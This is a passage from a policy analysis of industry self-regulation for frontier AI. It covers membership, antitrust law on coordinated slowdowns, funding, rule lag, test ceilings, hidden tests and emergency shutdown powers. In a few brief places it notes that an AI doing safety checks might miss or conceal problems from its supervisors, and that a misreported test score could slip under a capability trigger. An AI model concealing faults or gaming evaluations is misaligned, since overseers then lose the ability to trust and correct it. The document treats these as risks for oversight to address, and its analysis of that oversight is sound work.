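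From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports that covered employees make under SB 53, which should make it easier to judge whether these protections work. The number of reports alone will be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that employees have few concerns or that they are afraid to raise them. The state could learn much more by also asking how many reports changed a decision and how many of the people who made them still worked on safety at the same company two years later.

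## How few developers and fast change limit the design

None of the older industry bodies has overseen an industry as small and fast-changing as frontier AI. INPO has few members, but their reactors run for decades, while FINRA oversees thousands of firms.

| | Members | Technical change | Who must join | Who pays | Who sees inside | If a member breaks the rules | How people pass on skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
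| **INPO** | 22 | Slow | Nobody by law, but every operator has | Members | INPO staff and people from other plants | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, suspension | Loaned staff, accredited training |
| **Responsible Care** | About 160 in 1996 | Slow | Everyone in the trade association | Members | Outside auditors since 2005 | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | Advice between members |
| **FINRA** | More than 3,200 | Moderate | Every broker-dealer, by law | Members | FINRA's examiners | Fines, suspension or a ban | Permanent examiners |
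| **Frontier Model Forum** | 6 | Fast | Nobody | Members | Nobody | No published penalty | Working groups |
| **Thomas's proposed SRO** | Perhaps a dozen | Fast | Frontier developers, by law | Levy on computing | SRO staff | Fines, suspension of a model | Loaned staff, licensed safety officers |
| **White House accord** | 6 | Fast | Nobody | Each company | An auditor the company chooses | No direct penalty | No provision |
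| **OpenAI's embedded assessments** | 1 developer, 4 assessors | Fast | Nobody | Terms vary | The assessors, within limits | No penalty | Assessors work beside staff |
| **Illinois audits** | About 5 | Fast | Large developers, by law from 2028 | Each developer | An auditor the developer chooses | Fines of up to $3 million | No provision |

The entries on technical change are rough judgements, but the other contrasts are clear. INPO and FINRA can both penalize members that ignore them. INPO gets much of that power from an insurer and the NRC, and FINRA gets much of its power from the SEC. Responsible Care had no such backing, and the Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord have none. The Illinois audits have the force of law but provide no training. Of the AI arrangements compared here, only Thomas's combines compulsory membership with a way to pass on skill, and it has not been put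 into practice. Employees who speak out against their company depend mostly on separate laws for protection, such as California's SB 53.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and concludes that we can also learn from why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. For example, INPO visits nuclear plants every two years, but an AI developer may replace its leading model several times in that period.

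### A small membership

A small membership makes agreement and monitoring easier. Six companies can negotiate a common test in one room, and a body with 100 technical staff could assign 16 of them to each company. FINRA would need more than 51,000 examiners to match that ratio. Rivals also have a reason to want each other inspected. Thomas points out that any rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one will usually gain from its enforcement.

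Each departure does more damage when a body has few members. If members pay equal fees, a six-member body loses 17% of its income when one leaves, while a 22-member body loses less than 5%. The smaller body also loses that company's incident reports, which may be a sixth of everything it learns. A second departure can force a shared fund to close. Each member therefore has leverage even if it never threatens to leave, and expelling a member would hurt the body almost as much as the company.

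Compulsory membership removes that threat but not the dependence on a few payers. If fees followed revenue and one company earned half the industry's revenue, it would supply half the budget. Staff would know this when they wrote a critical report about that company. A reserve worth two years of spending would help the body survive a dispute over fees.

Having so few developers also makes it hard to keep incident reports anonymous. Suppose the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had three serious incidents in a quarter. A company that had two of them would know that a rival had the third, and might be able to tell which rival from recent news. Publishing yearly totals would hide more, but an incident description detailed enough for other companies to learn from would often identify the source.

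Independent board members are hard to find for a similar reason. FINRA counts people as independent if they have no material business relationship with a member. An AI body's members would include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which do business with much of the economy, so who qualified as independent would depend on what counted as "material". Academics who study frontier models may have research grants from one developer and former students at another. The body could find more candidates by appointing people from aviation or medicine and having its own technical staff explain the models to them. Those board members would then depend on the staff, which is a smaller risk than depending on the companies.

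Mutual insurance is also harder with few developers, because each bears a larger share of any loss. Trout recommends a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major developers against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. With only one insurer, developers could not seek more lenient terms from another. But five members sharing a $10 billion loss would owe $2 billion each, compared with about $450 million if there were 22. Trout thinks such an insurer is unlikely to form unless the law requires developers to buy cover.

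### Companies that own parts of each other

Even six members may represent fewer than six separate interests. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, an article in an AI newsletter, Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, has rights to its intellectual property until 2032, and receives a share of its revenue until 2030. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

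If OpenAI voted with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon on the Forum's board, the two pairs would have four of the six votes and could outvote Google and Meta whenever the pairs agreed. They may not vote this way, since Microsoft and OpenAI also compete for customers. But an investor that votes on whether to penalise a company it partly owns has a conflict of interest. Thomas sees independent governors as a defence against such voting blocs. A simpler rule would treat two companies as one voter when either owns more than a set share of the other, and exclude both from disciplinary cases about either.

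Suppliers of chips and computing power have a financial interest in how much developers train. Nvidia, which signed the White House accord, sells the chips that developers use for training, so it would lose sales if they trained fewer or smaller models. Cloud companies would lose sales too. But unlike an auditor, a cloud company can stop supplying the computing power a model runs on, so cloud companies could be useful for enforcement, provided that someone else decides when they must act.

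### What competition law allows

A safety agreement between AI developers is an agreement between competitors, so it is subject to Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, including "naked" agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a court might treat a joint pause in AI development as one of these.

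A developer can lawfully slow down on its own, but its rivals may then overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who thinks developers must coordinate for humanity to survive. Urging developers to slow down has not been enough. Felstead recalls that in 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every developer to pause for six months, and none did.

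The legal risk grows as companies move from sharing knowledge to restricting what they do. Two law-firm commentaries, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, broadly agree with Felstead on where the risks lie:

| Agreement | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing security flaws, incident reports and defences | Low | The information is technical and reveals no prices or business plans |
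| Joint safety research, with each company setting its own release dates | Low | It adds knowledge without limiting output |
| Common tests and capability thresholds | Moderate | They can affect which models reach the market, and when |
| Separate contracts with a shared auditor that can trigger pauses | Moderate to high | One company's failed test can stop another's work |
| A joint promise to pause or slow down | High | It limits output, so it may be illegal whatever the motive |

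The first row has official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Frontier Model Forum's warnings about jailbreaks are a similar kind of sharing.

A pause (the last row) is more likely to work if companies commit to it, notify each other, verify that the others have stopped and penalise anyone who cheats. Felstead notes that those features would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

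Safety is not a reliable antitrust defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from the dangers of price competition. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more hopeful, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the end, and that the law permits restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. His argument is strongest for a pause during which companies work together to remove a specific danger, and much weaker for a general promise to go more slowly.

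On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI*. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. The alleged agreement dates from 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three endorsed it. Huamani's (2026) *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* reports that the plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down by itself. Public support for an essay is weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed promise with dates, so the suit may fail. It could still deter companies, because a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the damages.

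Companies can also break competition law by agreeing to do too little for safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhausts, they agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could make the same mistake if they treated a common safety standard as a maximum. A standards body should therefore state that any member may exceed its standards.

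#### Guidance or an exemption

Developers have asked for more protection. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In his essay, Amodei asked only for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google.

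Guidance would be the quickest remedy. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began asking for views on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank, asked them to include explicit safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. In September the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Companies can also ask the department to review a specific plan in advance.

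Most of the unnamed experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance to an exemption, which is notable because the Chamber is a business lobby. One expert argued that agencies can withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. But guidance mainly describes what federal agencies will do. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, and a court may find the guidance persuasive but need not follow it.

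An exemption would bind the courts. Senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a separate bill from the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, shows what an exemption might contain:

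- It would cover only specified dangers, such as weapons development, theft of models, loss of control and AI that improves itself in ways that create such dangers.
- Companies could share information, or jointly delay training or release, only to reduce those dangers. No more than an insubstantial part of what they did could serve another purpose.
- Before a joint delay, they would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which danger they were addressing and what they would restrict.
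- If someone sued, the companies would have to prove good faith and the required purpose.
- The attorney general could seek to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the dangers overall.

These are sensible conditions, but the bill would let companies begin a joint delay without waiting for approval. It sets no maximum length, requires no outsider to verify that companies have stopped, and would keep their notices secret. A delay that was reasonable for two months could continue for a year without customers knowing why. Congress could require approval after a short emergency period, an end date, and a public notice that omits only the dangerous details.

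By April, three American companies were reportedly cooperating through the Frontier Model Forum against the copying of their models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* therefore overstates the problem when it argues for a targeted bill on the grounds that American companies are not cooperating in this way. A bill is needed more for joint delays, because guidance can reduce their legal risk only a little.

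Compulsory rules would avoid most of the problem. If a law required every developer to stop at a certain level of danger, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. This is another advantage of a supervised SRO over the developers' own Standards Authority.

### Rules that keep rivals out

The opposite worry is that safety rules will protect the largest developers from competition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He accused companies that seek both of wanting barriers to entry, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson is also investigating several leading AI companies and is a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*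 (2026). Companies that want the FTC's help can therefore expect him to question their requests closely.

If every developer had to spend $10 million a year on tests and audits, the cost would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 10% for one earning $100 million. The smaller company might have to raise more money or leave the market, even if its models were safer.

Tests can also exclude rivals. *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. Established companies might, in good faith, choose tests that suit their own methods, and a newcomer with a different kind of model would then have to prove that the tests were a poor fit.

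Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has suggested that the market already gives developers a strong incentive to make models behave, because customers will not buy a dangerous product. This is true of a model that deletes its user's files, but the incentive is weaker when the victims are strangers, as in the Hugging Face attack. Trout similarly argues that markets do much less to prevent catastrophic accidents that harm people outside the transaction.

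The concern that rules could keep new companies out is therefore a reason to design them carefully, and it does not show that an unregulated market would be safe. Small companies with weak models should have light duties, and public money could pay for a newcomer's first tests. But exempting every small company would be a mistake, because a small team can train a dangerous model if training becomes cheap enough.

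### Money or people

A body that hired 100 technical staff at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each would spend $100 million a year on them. That is 4% of the $2.5 billion that five companies would earn together if each just reached the $500 million revenue threshold for Illinois audits. The leading developers earn many times that threshold, so the share would be far smaller for them. Investors in AI also have plenty of money. *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, booked about $28.7 billion in unrealised AI-related gains in one quarter.

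Lawmakers have considered spending the same amount. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from fiscal 2027 to 2029. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The centre could pay 100 people $1 million each, with nothing left for computing power. It could pay 500 people $200,000 each, though it might not find that many.

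Finding experts for the new body would be the harder part, since even 100 people would be more than a quarter of the safety staff in the estimate for Mint. Higher salaries might attract them, but would not increase the total number of experts in the world.

Training would increase the supply of testers. If 30 experienced testers each supervised two newcomers for 18 months and then two more, they would train 120 people in three years. If supervisors earned $1 million a year and trainees $200,000, salaries would total $42 million a year, less than half the cost of the 100 experts. The main obstacle would be the supervisors' time, which developers would rather use for their own next launch.

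A well-funded body is therefore limited more by the supply of qualified people than by money. Lack of money can still be the immediate obstacle for a voluntary body, as the Frontier Model Forum's small budget shows, because companies that can easily afford to contribute may choose not to.

### How quickly a rule falls behind

METR has found that the length of software task that models can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, according to Felstead. If that continued, the length would grow about 23-fold over an 18-month rule cycle and about 1.7-fold over a three-month cycle.

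A rule could realistically take eighteen months to go into effect. Illinois's governor signed the state's audit law in July 2026, and the first audits start in January 2028. With that delay, a rule written for models that can work alone on two-hour tasks would first apply to models that can handle tasks of about 45 hours. Hassabis's proposed body might revise its tests every quarter, and in that time the models would advance from two-hour tasks to tasks of about three and a half hours.

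The calculation is sensitive to the trend, and Anthropic concedes that the apparently exponential growth may level off. If task length doubled every seven months, it would grow about sixfold in 18 months. Even that could undermine a monitoring rule that assumes a person will check an AI agent's work every hour or two.

Task length measures how long tasks take people, not how dangerous a model is, and METR's figure is for software tasks. A model could give someone the missing step in making a biological weapon in seconds, while another might spend days harmlessly tidying a database. Danger also depends on who can use the model, what systems it can reach and whether its safeguards work. A 23-fold increase in task length therefore doesn't mean 23 times as many accidents, and is useful mainly as a warning that rules may rest on outdated assumptions about what models can do unaided.

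### Tests and credentials that go out of date

A test has reached its ceiling when models score so high that their scores no longer show which is more capable. SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions. If a model answers 95% correctly, it misses only 16, and some of those may be badly worded or have a wrong answer in the key. The next model may be much more capable but score only two or three percentage points higher.

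Safety tests often provide better evidence when models fail than when they succeed. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory problems probably can't guide a novice through an experiment. Once models can answer nearly all the questions, the test no longer provides that reassurance, but it doesn't prove that a novice would succeed with a model's help. Testing that directly might require a trial with people in a laboratory, which takes months. A standards body should therefore start work on a harder test before models can answer nearly all the questions on the current one.

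Qualifications also go out of date. INPO's accreditation of a training programme lasts six years, which would be 18 doublings at the four-month rate. The trend is not reliable that far ahead, but a licence for AI testers could not last as long. Some of what testers know soon goes out of date, such as which prompts get the best performance from a particular model. More lasting skills include designing a fair comparison, spotting a suspicious result and refusing to sign when the evidence is weak.

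Only the skills that go out of date quickly would need a yearly check through supervised work. If 100 licence holders each spent one week a year on this, it would take about two years of one person's work, plus the supervisors' time. That is manageable, though some of the work would fall just before a launch, when developers can least spare their testers.

### When AI does the safety work

Developers increasingly use AI for AI research, including safety research, and this use could preserve human skill. Testers could use a model to search decades of incident reports for a failure like one they have just seen, and newcomers could use it to learn about old tests. The model could also run hundreds of routine checks, so experienced people could study the strange results. A small auditor would benefit most, because it could check more of a developer's work without hiring more experts.

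The same help could weaken that skill. People learn what a normal result looks like by running routine tests, and if a model runs them all, newcomers may never learn. Their supervisors may also end up approving reports they cannot reproduce. Nobody could then catch a problem that the model missed or concealed. Anthropic has a related worry that models that build their successors could pass on small flaws that become more common and less well understood.

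Automation may also affect who stays in safety work. Axios reports that some leading researchers expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI takes over more of their work. That gives them a reason to accept the highest offer now, so regulators that pay modestly have a harder time hiring them. If salaries later fell, auditors and public bodies might recruit more easily, but by then many people might have lost the habit of doing the work themselves.

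As far as is known, nobody has measured which effect is stronger. An industry body could find out by having human testers repeat a random sample of evaluations each quarter without AI help. If the testers found fewer planted faults over time, their skills would be declining. Companies would have to accept slower testing. They could also have a model from a different developer check the first model's work, although the two models may share blind spots.

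### Remedies for speed

Most ways to make oversight faster also make it less predictable for companies or harder for outsiders to check.

#### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider a rule. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI models for three years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Three years is short for a law, but the length of tasks AI models can complete would double nine times in that period if it doubled every four months.

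However, expiry dates make rules less stable. Companies may delay an expensive change if they expect a rule to lapse, and lobbyists get another chance to weaken the rule each time it comes up for renewal. A useful rule can also lapse because Congress is busy. The same draft would have renewed a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, which shows that even uncontroversial protections can be at risk of lapsing. It would be safer to put short expiry dates on technical details, such as thresholds and test lists, and keep the basic duties permanent. An old threshold could remain in force until its replacement was ready.

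#### Capability triggers

A capability trigger imposes a duty when a model can do something specific. Holland & Knight gives an example based on Amodei's proposal. If a model could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to meet specified alignment requirements before developing or deploying it further. The duty would apply at the right time even if progress were much faster or slower than expected.

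A trigger based on a test score works only if the test is honest. In the earlier example of the misreported virus test, a trigger set at 20 would have applied to the true result of 30 but not to the published figure of 12. An outside tester should therefore run the decisive test, with the best available prompts. Triggers also make planning harder, since a developer may not know until late in training which duties it will face. Whoever writes the test decides in practice which companies have to comply, so an elected legislature or a supervisor answerable to one should approve the test.

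#### Staff rotation

Moving staff between developers, auditors and a public body would keep their knowledge current, as staff loans do at INPO. But if a tester needs three months to learn a new company's systems, that takes up a sixth of an 18-month posting.

Rotation also weakens accountability, because the person who approved a model may have moved on before it causes harm. Signed records would help, as would requiring staff to answer questions about past decisions after they change jobs. Postings should overlap, because if everyone on a team rotated at once, nobody left would know why earlier decisions were made. Developers would still worry about trade secrets, and waiting periods that protected those secrets would leave scarce experts idle for part of their careers.

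#### Hidden tests

A good score means more on a secret test, like those Hassabis proposes. But secrecy makes it hard for a developer to challenge a faulty question and for the public to tell whether the test is demanding. Developers also have a reason to hire the few people who know the questions, and a developer may learn something about the test each time its model takes it.

A standards body could deal with some of this by publishing each test after retiring it. Outsiders could then check whether the questions were fair and whether the pass mark had slipped. Until then, a small panel with no stake in the result could hear complaints. The panel's judgement would matter most for tests on biological weapons, which might have to stay secret permanently.

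#### Emergency powers

Even a three-month rule cycle is too slow for a danger that develops within days. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two bills that address this. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to keep a working method of shutting them down. The bills would complement each other, because an order to stop works only if the company can carry it out.

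Emergency powers are the fastest remedy and the easiest to abuse. An official could use them to punish a company that had criticised the president, or hesitate to use them against a company whose models much of the government relied on. Secret evidence would make either hard to detect. A good law would require written reasons and a finding by technical experts, end an emergency order after perhaps 14 days unless a judge extended it, and make the government publish the evidence once it was safe to do so. These safeguards would slow the government only slightly if the company had to stop first and could challenge the order afterwards.

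Unjustified shutdowns would still harm customers, and after one or two of them officials might hesitate to act again. Drills would reduce that risk. INPO's teams watch reactor crews handle simulated emergencies, and an industry body could ask each developer to rehearse a shutdown every year. The rehearsal would show how long the shutdown took, which hospitals or businesses lost a service they needed, and whether the staff on duty knew who was allowed to give the order.
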